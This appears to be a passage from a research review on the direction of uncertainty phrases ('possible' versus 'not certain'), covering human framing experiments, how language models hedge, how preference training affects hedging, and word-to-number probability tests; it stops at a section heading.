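Here *N* is the number of probabilities being compared, including the one being judged, *R* is that probability's rank counting up from the lowest, and *r* is how good it seems on a scale from 0 to 1. A 40% chance compared with 10%, 20%, 30%, 30% and 50% ranks fifth out of six, so *r* is 0.8. Compared with 20%, 30%, 70%, 80% and 90%, it ranks third, so *r* is 0.4. If "possible" brings low probabilities to mind and "uncertain" brings high ones, the same 40% will seem promising after "possible" and disappointing after "uncertain".

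The model fitted 45 of the 60 students well enough to analyse, and their ratings mostly matched this pattern. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the researchers estimated the probabilities the students had in mind from the ratings. A student who gave lower ratings after negative phrases for some other reason would also appear to be comparing them with high probabilities.

Honda and colleagues argue that the effect of direction isn't a bias, because listeners are making a sensible inference from the speaker's choice. Researchers have long disputed whether such framing effects are irrational. *On glasses half full or half empty* points out that we need to settle what a listener can reasonably take a description to mean before we ask whether their choice was rational.

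Even a correct inference about the reference point isn't always useful. It can help a patient choose between treatments, since "better than expected" suggests that the treatment compares well with the others. A tenant who knows that the chance of a refund is exactly 30% gains nothing from learning that the writer had expected 50%. But if the tenant has been told only that a refund is "possible", a hint that the chance is higher than one might think helps to narrow it down.

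### Recommendations and warnings

Listeners may also take a phrase as advice. In Collins and Mandel's second experiment, 601 Americans and Canadians imagined asking a financial adviser about a stock. The adviser said the stock was "likely" or "unlikely" to rise substantially, or had "about a 75% chance" or "about a 25% chance" of doing so. Before learning how the stock performed, participants rated how clearly the forecast communicated a probability and how clearly it communicated a recommendation.

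The adviser hadn't recommended anything. Still, "unlikely" conveyed a recommendation more clearly than a probability, by about half a standard deviation (*d* = 0.46), while "about a 25% chance" conveyed a probability more clearly than a recommendation (*d* = 0.48). For "likely", the difference was small enough to be due to chance, so the result for words comes mostly from the negative phrase. The wording of the question also implied that the forecast contained a recommendation, which may have led people to look for one, but people who read percentages answered the same question.

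These participants interpreted "unlikely" as a 48% chance on average, far above the 25% that Collins and Mandel intended. But they still understood the word more clearly as advice not to buy than as a probability.

After participants learned the outcome, they judged the adviser largely by whether the implied advice had worked out. The adviser's credibility correlated at 0.60 with a measure that combined how clear the recommendation was with whether the forecast proved right. Once Collins and Mandel accounted for this measure, the numerical distance between the forecast and the outcome made practically no difference to credibility. Some of this correlation is expected, because the measure includes whether the forecast was right.

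Teigen and Brun's treatment experiment suggests that numbers are less clear as advice than phrases. About 91% of people would recommend the treatment after "some possibility" and 32% after "quite uncertain". Teigen reports that in a third group, which got only a numerical probability, 58% would recommend it and 42% would advise against it.

Speakers sometimes choose their words with the listener's decision in mind. Dhami and Mandel report that Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change authors have admitted choosing probability terms to suit policymakers who wanted information they could act on. Collins and Mandel would prefer experts to separate forecasts from advice, giving forecasts as numbers and advice as reasoned arguments.

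### Politeness

A speaker may also hedge to soften bad news. A doctor might say that a tumour is "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is, and save "probably" for cases where they are nearly certain. Teigen notes that patients often recognise such understatements, but can misunderstand if they take them literally. In a study that Dhami and Mandel review, people had to tell a friend about a 50% chance that the friend's stocks would lose value. Those who wanted to spare the friend's feelings were more likely to call it "a small probability", while those who only wanted to inform were more likely to say "evenly probable".

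People also hedge more when speaking to someone of higher status, such as a manager or teacher, according to the research that *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* reviews. Listeners allow for tact, so they take "possible" to mean a higher probability when it describes deafness than when it describes insomnia, even if the two conditions are equally common. Hedging protects the speaker too, since a speaker who turns out to be wrong loses more credibility after a confident claim than after a hedged one.

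Most of this evidence concerns how weak a phrase is, not which way it points. "A small probability" that the stocks will fall still points toward the fall, and the word "small" softens the news. Direction seems to matter more when people disagree. Teigen reports that speakers choose negative phrases to correct an estimate that is too high, and positive phrases to correct one that is too low. "That's not certain" is also a gentler way to say "I think you're wrong", so the listener has to decide whether the speaker thinks the probability is 60% or is politely saying no.

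### Why most uncertainty phrases are positive

People use positive phrases far more than negative ones. Researchers' lists of phrases usually contain two to three times as many positive terms as negative ones, and the imbalance is even larger when people describe chance events in their own words. Teigen adds that "likely" is much more common than "unlikely" in most texts.

Positive terms are also the neutral ones. People ask how likely something is, not how unlikely, just as they ask how tall somebody is, not how short. Linguists call such terms unmarked. A negative term is marked, usually by "not" or "un-", and tends to imply that somebody has already suggested what it denies. "It's not certain that she'll come" makes most sense if somebody expected her to come.

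Even when people talk about danger, they tend to use a word that points toward the event. In a study that Teigen recalls, people explained why activities such as mountain climbing were risky. They always mentioned how bad the consequences were, but mentioned the probability in fewer than 10–15% of cases. The word they favoured was "can", as in "you can fall and be killed".

Some of the imbalance probably comes from what people choose to write about. Writers mention things they expect to happen more often than things they don't, which would make "likely" common even if they had no preference for positive wording.

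A chatbot whose hedges are mostly positive may just be following ordinary usage. Showing a directional bias would require comparing its phrases with those people use for the same probabilities in similar situations. A fifty-fifty split would be a poor baseline, because a model that used positive and negative phrases equally often would sound strangely doubtful.

The default also makes positive phrases less informative. In an invented example, a doctor uses a positive phrase 90% of the time when a treatment looks better than expected, 70% of the time when it looks worse, and a negative phrase otherwise. Both cases are equally common. After a positive phrase, the probability that the treatment looks better than expected is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7), or about 56%. After a negative phrase, it is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3), or 25%. The positive phrase changes the probability by about 6 percentage points from the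 initial 50%, and the negative phrase changes it by 25. A listener might therefore reasonably pay more attention to "uncertain" than to "possible".

### Plain statements and claims of certainty

A speaker can also leave out any sign of confidence or doubt. In nine studies with 2,784 participants, Teigen and Juanchich (2024), in *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?*, found that people often trusted a plain statement more than the same statement with "certain" added. This is unexpected because official scales put "certain" at the top.

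In the first study, participants imagined asking two men in a pub about driving distances. Alfred says that one town is 50 miles away. Bruno says he is certain that another town is 50 miles away. A modest majority of those who read this version (58%) thought Alfred was more confident. Seeing the two statements together may have drawn attention to the word "certain". In six of the later studies, Teigen and Juanchich avoided this problem by giving the two kinds of statement to different people.

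They suggest several reasons for the effect. People don't normally vouch for something that nobody disputes, so listeners can infer from "certain" that there is a disagreement. Listeners can also infer that the speaker is making a judgment instead of reporting a fact. With quantities, "certain" can mean "at least", so if it is certain that Henry made four errors, he may have made five. The wording around it also matters, because people found "it is certain" more credible than "I am certain".

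Adding "certain" can make people less sure, even though it is a positive phrase that stands for the highest probability on the scale. This is good evidence for the pragmatic account, since people seem to be wondering why the speaker needed to add it.

Listeners also tend to treat an answer with no hedge as an established fact, which is risky if a chatbot answers plainly whether or not it is right. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* recounts a March 2025 test in which the Columbia Journalism Review asked chatbots to identify news articles from short extracts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time but hedged in only 7.5% of its responses.

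### When the speaker is a language model

Listeners have learned these inferences from other people, who have expectations, give advice and try not to hurt others' feelings. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* points out that language models have no social motives or intention to deceive, although their answers can resemble those of people who do. A person also tends to use a fairly consistent set of uncertainty phrases, which others can get used to, but a model's phrases are probably not as consistent.

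One study tested how much a model's hedging depends on the social setting by putting 250 trivia questions to six commercial models, all now well behind the best ones. The prompts gave the model different roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a suspect under interrogation. In a neutral setting, most models either expressed no uncertainty or expressed it only in words or only in numbers. In settings with a strict hierarchy, such as a citizen addressing a monarch, they almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both words and numbers. The questions were the same, so the added hedging came from the role.

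To check whether the wording matched the models' accuracy, the researchers used a statistic called Yule's *Y*:

*Y* = (√(*ad*) − √(*bc*)) / (√(*ad*) + √(*bc*))

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers of correct and wrong answers with strengtheners, and *c* and *d* are the numbers of correct and wrong answers with weakeners. *Y* is 1 if a model uses strengtheners only when it is right and weakeners only when it is wrong, and −1 if it does the reverse. If *a* is 40, *b* is 10, and *c* and *d* are both 20, *Y* is about 0.33. The models' scores covered the whole range from perfect to reversed use. In the worst settings, a user who trusted the more confident answers would have done worse than one who ignored the wording.

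A model may also write "possibly" partly because the word is common. Phrases that were more common in several collections of text also tended to be more common in the models' answers, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.53. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models had been trained on those collections.

However, a phrase can be informative without any intention behind it. Sher and McKenzie's argument requires only that the speaker's choice varies with some circumstance the listener cares about, and they note that speakers may not be conscious of what influences their choice. Models learn from text in which people respond to high estimates with "not certain" and to low ones with "a chance", and they may well reproduce that pattern. In the earlier example, a model with the doctor's rates of 90% and 70% would be just as informative as the doctor. If the model used positive phrases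 90% of the time in both cases, the probability would stay at 50% whichever phrase the user read.

Some inferences from a phrase's direction are safer than others. The direction may be a fairly reliable hint about the reference point, because the user's expectation is often in the conversation. Someone who writes "surely the deposit is refundable" and gets the reply "that's not certain" can reasonably conclude that they were too confident. But *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* cites a finding by Sicilia and colleagues that a user's own uncertainty affects the model's. A hesitant user may then get a hesitant answer and mistake it for independent evidence.

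Treating the phrase as a recommendation is riskier. Writing to a landlord takes little effort, so a 30% chance of recovering a deposit makes it worthwhile. A friend who understood this would probably say "it's possible" to encourage the tenant. If a model writes "doubtful" only because 30% is low, the tenant may wrongly take it as advice not to write, and lose the chance to recover the deposit.

Users can also misjudge a risk by allowing for politeness. Bonnefon and Villejoubert found that people take "possibly" to mean a higher probability when it introduces a criticism or an imposition. A user who adjusts a chatbot's bad news in the same way will overestimate the danger if the model wasn't understating it, but will be about right if the model has learned the human habit of understatement.

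A reversed pattern would also be useful if users knew to interpret the hedges in reverse. They usually don't, and a pattern that changes with the setting is hard to learn from experience. Scores on Yule's *Y* don't show whether direction is informative, because "possible" and "uncertain" both count as weakeners. To test this, researchers would have to vary the user's stated expectation or what the user could lose by acting, keep the probability fixed, and count how often the model uses positive and negative phrases.

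## Studies of model answers: which uncertainty phrases appear, and where the habit comes from

No published study appears to have counted positive and negative hedges separately in language models' answers. Researchers have instead sorted hedges by strength, but some have published lists of the phrases they found, which readers can sort into positive and negative.

### Hedges in the models of 2023

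Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) published one such list, with counts, in *Relying on the Unreliable*. They tested nine models publicly available in 2023, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and three sizes of LLaMA-2. They combined each of 284 multiple-choice questions, from a test that covers 57 subjects, with 49 different instructions, which made 125,244 queries across the nine models.

When the models were given only the question, about 5% of their answers contained any marker of confidence or doubt. The share rose to 16% when they were told to explain their reasoning step by step, and to 65% when they were told to express how certain they were. Excluding the question-only prompts, an average of 20% of answers contained strengtheners, which express confidence (such as "I am certain"), and 14% contained weakeners, which express doubt. Six of the nine models used significantly more strengtheners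 than weakeners, Claude 2 was more balanced, and two of the smaller models used more weakeners.

Answers with a strengthener were right 53% of the time, and answers with a weakener were right 32% of the time. Guessing would give 25%. The phrases were therefore some guide to accuracy, but nearly half of the answers with a strengthener were wrong.

To find the markers, Zhou and colleagues read the answers, wrote search patterns for the phrases they noticed and checked random samples by hand. They repeated this six times, until the patterns were over 90% accurate, and ended up with 76 different strengtheners and 105 different weakeners. Many of the weakeners are versions of "not certain", so the count of 105 is evidence of varied wording but not of a mix of positive and negative phrases.

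Many answers contained neither strengtheners nor weakeners. Markers of some kind appeared in 57% of answers, so at least 23% contained only markers that Zhou and colleagues placed between the two. This middle group probably includes positive phrases such as "it's likely" and "I'm fairly confident". The published tables of common phrases omit this group, so a count of hedges based on them will tend to make the models look more negative than they were.

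### Hedges in newer models

In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) studied whether a model uses a given hedge for the same level of confidence each time, even if people would use that hedge for a different level. They tested 13 newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They told the models to convey their level of uncertainty by hedging, with at most one marker per sentence.

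They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by having it answer the same question 20 more times and checking how many of the new answers contradicted the sentence. If 5 of the 20 do and the rest agree, the confidence is 0.75. They then averaged this over all the sentences that contain a given marker *E*:

*m*(*E*) = (1/*S*) Σ conf(*s*)

Here *S* is the number of sentences that contain the marker, and conf(*s*) is the model's confidence in sentence *s*.

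The average confidence for each phrase was fairly stable within one set of questions and less stable between sets. When Qwen3-32B used "possibly", its average confidence was 0.50 on questions about people and works, many of them obscure, and 0.86 on science exam questions. For "probably", the averages were 0.66 and 0.96. So "possibly" in a science answer expressed more confidence than "probably" in an answer about people and works.

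Most models seemed to rank their markers consistently across sets of questions, but much of this consistency came from the contrast between hedging and not hedging. For GPT-5, the average rank correlation was 0.83 when Liu and Cohan counted plain statements as a marker, and 0.33 when they left them out. Leaving them out lowered the correlation for 11 of the 13 models. Whether a model hedges is therefore more informative than which hedge it uses. If confidence has little influence on the choice between "possibly" and "I'm not certain", habit or the wording of the prompt may have more.

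Liu and Cohan give figures for six of Qwen3-32B's hedges, all positive, across all 11 sets: "probably", "likely", "presumably", "apparently", "might" and "possibly". The model also used negative phrases, such as "I am uncertain that Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade, Serbia". It gave a consistent answer all 20 times it was asked again, so its other answers didn't reflect the doubt this phrase expressed.

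In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) gave 200 questions with the correct answers to each of four models (GPT-5, Grok-3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They asked each model to write ten hedged sentences per question at each of five levels of confidence, from high confidence to complete uncertainty.

The paper prints one full set of 50 sentences, about how old the pianist Ken Noda was when he was invited to play at the White House. The ten at the top level are plain statements, the ten at the bottom are refusals to answer, and the 30 in between are hedged. Of the hedged answers, 26 point toward the age given, with phrases such as "I believe", "it's possible" and "there's a chance". The other four combine doubt with a positive phrase, as in "I'm not certain, but it might have been when he was 20". None of the 30 describes the age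 given as doubtful or unlikely.

The task explains much of this. The models had to convey the same answer at every level, and "it is doubtful that he was 20" would have conveyed a different one. Similarly, when a model answers an open question, it chooses the answer it finds most probable and then hedges it, and people rarely give an answer just to argue against it. A question such as "Is my deposit refundable?" is different, because the user has chosen the outcome and the model may well think it improbable. Almost any writer would use mostly positive phrases when answering open questions, so such questions are a poor test of directional bias.

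The hedges newer models use by default aren't very informative. Tao and colleagues turned the wording of each answer into a confidence score and measured how often a correct answer scored higher than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. On a set of hard factual questions, GPT-5 scored 0.50 by default and 0.53 when told to hedge if uncertain. The same instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4 from 0.62 to 0.82. Giving GPT-5 more time to reason improved its hedging substantially.

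Positive words are also common in the text that models produce while working out an answer. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) examined four models solving mathematics problems and looked for single words that tend to accompany expressions of uncertainty. "Maybe" had a frequency of 32.9%, "perhaps" 8.2%, "might" 6.6% and "seems" 3.3%. All four words are positive, but a search for single words can't find "not sure" or "not certain". A model's reasoning may contain many guesses that never reach the user.

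Duan and colleagues found that larger models used a wider variety of uncertainty phrases than smaller ones, though the prompt gave the models a list to choose from. A wider variety allows a model to use both positive and negative phrases, but it doesn't show that the model does so.

### Sorting the commonest weakeners by direction

Zhou and colleagues list the 20 weakeners that their models used most, with 19,186 uses in total. The table below sorts these phrases by what each one appears to do.

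| What the phrase does | Phrases | Uses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points toward an outcome | "it is possible", "it could be" | 2,584 | 13% |
| Points away from an outcome | "seems unlikely" | 1,192 | 6% |
| Denies certainty, clarity or full accuracy | 15 phrases, including "I'm not sure", "not completely certain" and "it is not clear" | 12,675 | 66% |
| Declines to answer | "I cannot provide a definitive answer", "I don't know" | 2,735 | 14% |

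This is an interpretation of a published list, which gives the phrases without the rest of the sentence. Nobody has run the sentence-completion test on these phrases in the models' own sentences.

"It is possible" and "it could be" are easy to classify as positive, since "it is possible that the answer is B, because ..." would be followed by a reason in favour of B. "Seems unlikely" is negative because it would be followed by a reason against. But in a multiple-choice test, a model may write "option C seems unlikely" to rule out an option it doesn't choose, which is negative about C but makes the user more confident in the model's answer. Some uses of "it is possible" may also concern options that the model later rejected.

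Phrases that decline to answer have no clear direction, because they don't name an outcome. "I don't know" gives the user no reason to believe either that the deposit is refundable or that it isn't. A user may still find the phrase discouraging because it doesn't answer the question.

The remaining two thirds of uses deny certainty and are negative in form. Most contain "not" or "un-", and people who read "not completely certain" in a forecast say that it draws attention to the event not happening. On this evidence alone, most of the hedges that models used in 2023 would be negative.

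### "I'm not sure, but it's X"

Many of these phrases probably introduced an answer rather than argued against one. For example, a model asked for the capital of Mauritania might write "I'm not sure, but it's Nouakchott".

The sentence-completion test gives different results for similar wordings. "I'm not sure that it's Nouakchott, because ..." calls for a reason for doubt, such as never having studied the region, while "I'm not sure, but it's Nouakchott, because ..." calls for a reason to think that it is Nouakchott. The second version expresses doubt about how much the speaker knows, but the sentence as a whole still points toward the answer.

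In Liu and Cohan's tests, GPT-5 wrote that it was "not completely sure" who had written the first episode of the television series *Lost*, and then named two writers. To compare hedges across many answers, the researchers extracted each one from its sentence, so their data include only "not completely sure" from this sentence. A coder who saw only those three words would call the hedge negative, but one who saw the whole sentence would probably call it positive or mixed.

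The order of the two halves may also matter. One of the Ken Noda sentences, "Perhaps Ken Noda was 20, but I can't say for sure", ends with the doubt, and "but" usually gives more weight to what follows it. A reader could take this sentence as a warning and "I can't say for sure, but perhaps he was 20" as a suggestion.

A study of direction would therefore need to code whole sentences, with a separate category for mixed ones. Coders could also record what the doubt is about. "It's doubtful that the deposit is refundable" is about the deposit, while "I'm not sure whether the deposit is refundable" is about the speaker's knowledge and gives no reason for or against a refund. The earlier experiments on decisions mostly used phrases about the outcome itself, so their results may not apply to answers that describe the model's own uncertainty.

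Automatic counts can hide direction in another way. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) counted hedges with a fixed list of 12 entries. Ten are positive, including "might", "perhaps" and "likely", and only "unclear" and "uncertain" are negative. "Unlikely", "doubtful" and "not sure" aren't on the list. The study also discarded any match within three words after a negation such as "not", so "not likely" didn't count. These rules are sensible for counting hedges in general, but a study of direction that used them would find mostly positive phrases whatever the models wrote.

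### An index of direction

A simple index makes it easier to compare sets of answers:

*L* = (*P* − *N*) / (*P* + *N*)

*P* is the number of positive phrases and *N* the number of negative ones. *L* is 1 if all the phrases are positive, −1 if all are negative and 0 if there are equally many of each. For example, if a model used 60 positive and 20 negative phrases, *L* would be (60 − 20)/(60 + 20), or 0.5.

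For the 20 most common weakeners of 2023, *L* depends almost entirely on how one treats phrases used to deny certainty. All three values below exclude phrases used to decline to answer.

| Treatment of phrases such as "I'm not sure" | *P* | *N* | *L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, because of their form | 2,584 | 13,867 | −0.69 |
| Left out as unclear | 2,584 | 1,192 | 0.37 |
| Positive, if an answer always follows | 15,259 | 1,192 | 0.86 |

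The true value presumably lies between the first and last rows, but that range covers most of the scale, so we can't tell from the list even whether these models leaned positive or negative.

A value of *L* also means little without a human baseline, since ordinary English leans positive too. Researchers' lists contain two or three positive terms for every negative one, which corresponds to an *L* between 0.33 and 0.5. This gives only a rough idea of the baseline, because the lists include each phrase once, however often people use it.

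The comparison also has to hold the probability fixed. Suppose that a model and a group of human writers have identical habits. For outcomes with an 80% chance, both have an *L* of 0.8, and for outcomes with a 20% chance, both have an *L* of 0. If three quarters of the model's hedges concern the 80% outcomes, its overall *L* is 0.6. If only one quarter of the human hedges do, the human *L* is 0.2. The model looks much more positive, but only because it was describing more probable outcomes. A measure of directional bias should therefore compare the two at each probability *p*:

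*B*(*p*) = *L*(model, *p*) − *L*(people, *p*)

In this example, *B* is 0 at both probabilities.

Researchers should set the probability *p* themselves, for instance by telling both the model and the human writers that 40 out of 100 similar deposits were refunded. Inferring *p* from the phrase would be unreliable, because Petridis and colleagues found that models assign higher probabilities to "unlikely" than people do.

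Another weakness of *L* is that it leaves out plain statements, so a model that hedges 8 answers in 1,000 can get the same score as one that hedges 800. *L* is also imprecise in small samples. With 60 positive and 20 negative phrases, the 95% interval runs from about 0.31 to 0.69, assuming that each phrase is an independent choice. Finally, *L* does not show which outcome each sentence names, so coders should record that separately.

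The existing comparisons with human writers measure only how much people and models hedge, and their results conflict. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) had people and models try to influence others' answers in a quiz. People used hedging words roughly 40% more often than the models did. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, compared 150 essays and articles by people with 75 by models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models' texts contained about twice as much of what Bakhshi calls performed hesitancy, wording that sounds uncertain but doesn't connect the doubt to any evidence.

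The two results are compatible because the studies used different tasks and definitions of a hedge. Bakhshi's prompt also told the models to acknowledge a counterargument and engage honestly with uncertainty, while the human authors had written for magazines and websites without those instructions. The prompt may therefore explain some of the models' extra hesitancy. A comparison of how often people and models use positive and negative uncertainty phrases would have the same problem unless both received the same instructions.

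### Ordinary text as a cause

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text, so it should tend to prefer phrases that are common there. The test that asked six commercial models trivia questions supports this for uncertainty phrases in general, because phrases that were common in several text collections also tended to be common in the models' answers. People use positive phrases much more than negative ones, so if models copy this habit, they should favor positive phrases about as much as people do, and *B* should be close to zero.

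Nobody has tested either prediction at a fixed probability. Qwen3-32B's positive hedges fit the idea, but the 2023 list is harder to explain this way. Its second most common weakener, with 1,931 uses, was "I cannot provide a definitive answer". That phrase is surely much rarer in ordinary writing than "maybe" or "perhaps", yet neither of those is in the top 20. Something after the first stage of training, or in the prompts, must have made such phrases more common.

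### Preference training as a cause

After the first stage, companies usually train a model further on people's judgments of its answers. In one common method, annotators compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices and gives each answer a score. The company then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly.

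Zhou and colleagues found that models used more weakeners than strengtheners before this training, and the reverse afterward. To find out why, they tested an open reward model on answers to questions about capital cities, using about 30 phrases that models commonly produce. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, answers with strengtheners 0.82, and answers with weakeners −1.86.

A model trained against these scores would learn to avoid both weakeners and strengtheners, because the reward model gives its highest scores to answers that don't comment on certainty. The gap in score between a plain statement and a strengthener is larger than the gap between a strengthener and a weakener. This preference for plain statements may help to explain why the bare questions produced so few markers of either kind.

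The annotators' own preferences were much weaker. In the datasets used to train the reward model, weakeners appeared in 5.02% of the answers that annotators rejected and 4.47% of those they chose, while strengtheners appeared in 2.95% and 2.72%. In pairs of answers, annotators preferred those with weakeners 8% less often than those with strengtheners and 9% less often than plain ones. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as a bias against uncertainty. But the answers in a pair could differ in many other ways. An answer that contains "I'm not sure" may also be vaguer or less accurate, so annotators could have rejected some of these answers for good reason.

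*One Bias After Another* (2026) avoids this problem by adding an expression of uncertainty to the start of an otherwise unchanged answer. All the reward models tested significantly preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged one, though a sensible reward model would do the opposite. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. These reward models therefore penalise the hedge itself.

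None of this predicts a change in direction. If training removes the same fraction of positive and negative hedges, leaving a share *k* of each, the index stays where it was:

(*kP* − *kN*) / (*kP* + *kN*) = (*P* − *N*) / (*P* + *N*)

Direction changes only if training penalises one kind of hedge more than the other. Annotators might well dislike negative phrases more, since "it's doubtful that you'll get the money back" can sound less helpful than "you might get the money back". A trained model would then lean more positive than the text it learned from, and *B* would be above zero. This is plausible, but the published scores can't support it because they average over weakeners of both directions. It would be easy to test by giving a reward model pairs of answers that differ only in using "it is possible" or "it is not certain", and comparing the scores.

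Training can also push the other way. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a method for training a model to write image captions, in which the reward shrinks if a caption hedges too much:

*R* ← *R* · exp(−*c* · max(0, *n* − *n*₀))

*R* is the reward, *n* is the number of hedges in the caption, *n*₀ is the number allowed without a penalty, which depends on the caption's length, and *c* is 0.1. One hedge above *n*₀ multiplies the reward by about 0.905, and five multiply it by about 0.607.

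The formula treats all hedges alike, but the program detects only those on a fixed list, such as "possibly", "probably", "seems" and "might be", all of which are positive. Five extra uses of "might be" reduce a caption's reward by about 39%, while five uses of "it is not clear whether" don't reduce it. A model trained this way could learn to hedge less, as intended, or to use negative phrases instead. *ClaimDiff-RL* doesn't report whether the remaining hedges are positive or negative. The method applies to captions, not advice, but it shows that a developer can unintentionally penalise one kind of uncertainty phrase and not the other.

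### The wording of the question as a cause

Some of the negative phrases in the 2023 list may have come from Zhou and colleagues' own instructions to the models. In several of these, they asked for "expressions of uncertainty", "phrases of doubt" or "hesitations". In one, they asked for the reasoning "even if you're not 100% certain about every step", and "not 100% certain" appears 723 times in the answers. In another, they asked the model to acknowledge where it was "unsure", and "I am unsure" appears 549 times. They also mentioned certainty in many of the instructions, for balance, which makes sense for a study of strength. But words such as "uncertain" and "unsure" are themselves negative, so a model that repeated them would use more negative hedges.

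Eight of the 49 instructions asked only for an explanation and didn't mention certainty. If the models were copying the instructions' wording, their hedges should be less negative under those eight. Recounting the hedges in the original answers could test this. But copying can't be the whole explanation, because Liu and Cohan's instruction also used the word "uncertainty", and the six hedges they report for Qwen3-32B are all positive.

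Users' questions could have a similar effect. "Is there a chance I'll get my deposit back?" contains a positive phrase, while "Is it doubtful that I'll get my deposit back?" contains a negative one. A model that echoes its user's wording would give the first tenant a positive phrase and the second a negative one, even if their contracts were the same. Any overall lean would therefore depend on how users tend to phrase their questions. It would probably be positive, since people usually ask how likely something is rather than how unlikely.

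The best evidence that such wording matters comes from *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026). They wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal rights, in which somebody has to decide whether to act. The chance of a good outcome was 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%. One version of each scenario gave the chance that the good outcome would happen ("80% chance of success"), and another gave the chance that it wouldn't ("20% chance of not succeeding"). Seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain" and explain briefly.

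The recommendation changed between the two versions of the question in 32.4% of cases. It switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.6% of cases. The most common change was from "uncertain" when the question named success to "no" when it named failure, and the second most common was from "yes" to "uncertain". The overall rate of change ranged from 22% for one of the Qwen models to 63% for GPT-4o-mini.

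Three people also rated 140 pairs of answers without knowing which version of the question each answer came from. On a scale from 1 to 5, the answers to the failure version presented the action as riskier, with an average of 3.51 compared with 3.24 for the other version. The ratings of how certain the answers sounded didn't differ reliably. So the wording of the question changed what the answers emphasised without clearly changing how certain they sounded, and a study that measured only certainty could have missed the change.

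Zhang and colleagues recorded the models' recommendations and ratings but not their phrasing, so we don't know whether the hedges changed direction too. To test this, researchers could give both versions of each of the study's paired questions to a model before and after preference training, and have people complete the hedged sentences from its answers. If the hedges changed with the outcome named in the question, the likely cause would be the user's wording. Training would be the likely cause if the hedges became more positive after it, whichever outcome the question named.

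## Word-to-number tests: what probability models attach to each phrase

When a model writes that a refund is "unlikely", the user has to guess how unlikely. In a word-to-number test, researchers ask people and models what probability such a phrase stands for, then compare the average answers.

In August 2026, Petridis and colleagues published a test of 11 phrases, from "impossible" to "certain", on 19 models. The models ranged from small open ones, such as Llama3-8B, to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers asked each model for the probability that "the event described by the word" would happen, as a whole number from 0 to 100. The prompt defined 0 as never, 50 as a coin flip and 100 as always, because some models had read the scale backwards in early trials. Each model answered ten times per phrase. In a second version of the test, the models also had to explain their number in three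 or four sentences.

For the human estimates, the researchers used averages that Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz published in 1990, which combine the results of 20 earlier studies.

### Models give higher numbers than people

The models put the phrases in the same order as people do, and nearly all of them agreed with people about "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They tended to give higher numbers than people did for the other phrases, both positive ones such as "likely" and negative ones such as "unlikely", with or without an explanation (p < .01 in each case).

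The largest difference was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at about 37%. The models also disagreed with each other more about this phrase than about any other, as do people. Some people take it to mean almost zero and others about 50%, so few readers may take it to mean about 37%.

How much the models overrate "possible" depends on which human figure they are compared with. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* cites studies in which the word stood for anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. In Duan and colleagues' table of human judgments, it stands for 46%, based on 2,663 ratings. The Norwegian students mentioned earlier averaged 52.6%, and by that figure the models would not overrate the word at all. The prompt's mention of a coin flip may also have drawn the models toward 50% for such a vague word.

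Asking for an explanation made most models more consistent across attempts, but it didn't remove the upward shift. Several of the newer models varied more on "possible" when asked to explain, perhaps because their explanations used a different meaning each time. Some explanations led to badly wrong answers. GPT-OSS-20B once gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% after an explanation about how often the prompt's wording would occur in ordinary text. With only ten answers per phrase, a few mistakes like this can noticeably change a model's average.

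Earlier findings are partly consistent with these. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 123 people on 17 phrases. GPT-4 differed reliably from people on 12 of them and GPT-3.5 on 11. The medians for people and GPT-4 were 15 points apart for "likely" and 10 points apart for both "probable" and "unlikely". These are absolute differences, so they don't show whose median was higher.

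The study has since appeared in the journal *npj Complexity*. Ballon's April 2026 article from the researchers' university, *When “Probably” Isn’t Enough*, reports that models and people differed on 13 of the 17 phrases in the published version. People took "likely" to mean a probability of about two thirds, while GPT-4 often put it closer to four fifths. This matches the upward shift for positive phrases.

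The evidence on low probabilities is more mixed. In *A comparison of human and GPT-4 use of probabilistic phrases*, Maloney, Dal Martello and colleagues (2024) treated the test as a coordination game in which one player turns a probability into a phrase and the other tries to recover the probability. They gave 23 phrases to GPT-4 and 50 people. Half the people imagined a doctor describing a side effect, and the other half a financial consultant describing an investment. GPT-4 did both. Overall, GPT-4's numbers were at least as close to other people's as a typical person's were.

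The researchers also fitted a straight line to each set of answers, after leaving out one outlier from each. For medical advice, the line was

human estimate = 11.35 + 0.825 × GPT-4's estimate

For medical advice, a GPT-4 estimate of 20% corresponds on this line to a human estimate of about 28%, and 80% corresponds to about 77%. GPT-4 therefore rated low-probability phrases lower than people did. For investment advice, the corresponding human estimates were about 18% and 68%, so GPT-4's estimates were slightly higher than people's at the bottom and much higher at the top. The upward shift is therefore better supported for phrases like "likely" than for phrases like "unlikely".

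### Do negative phrases shift more than positive ones?

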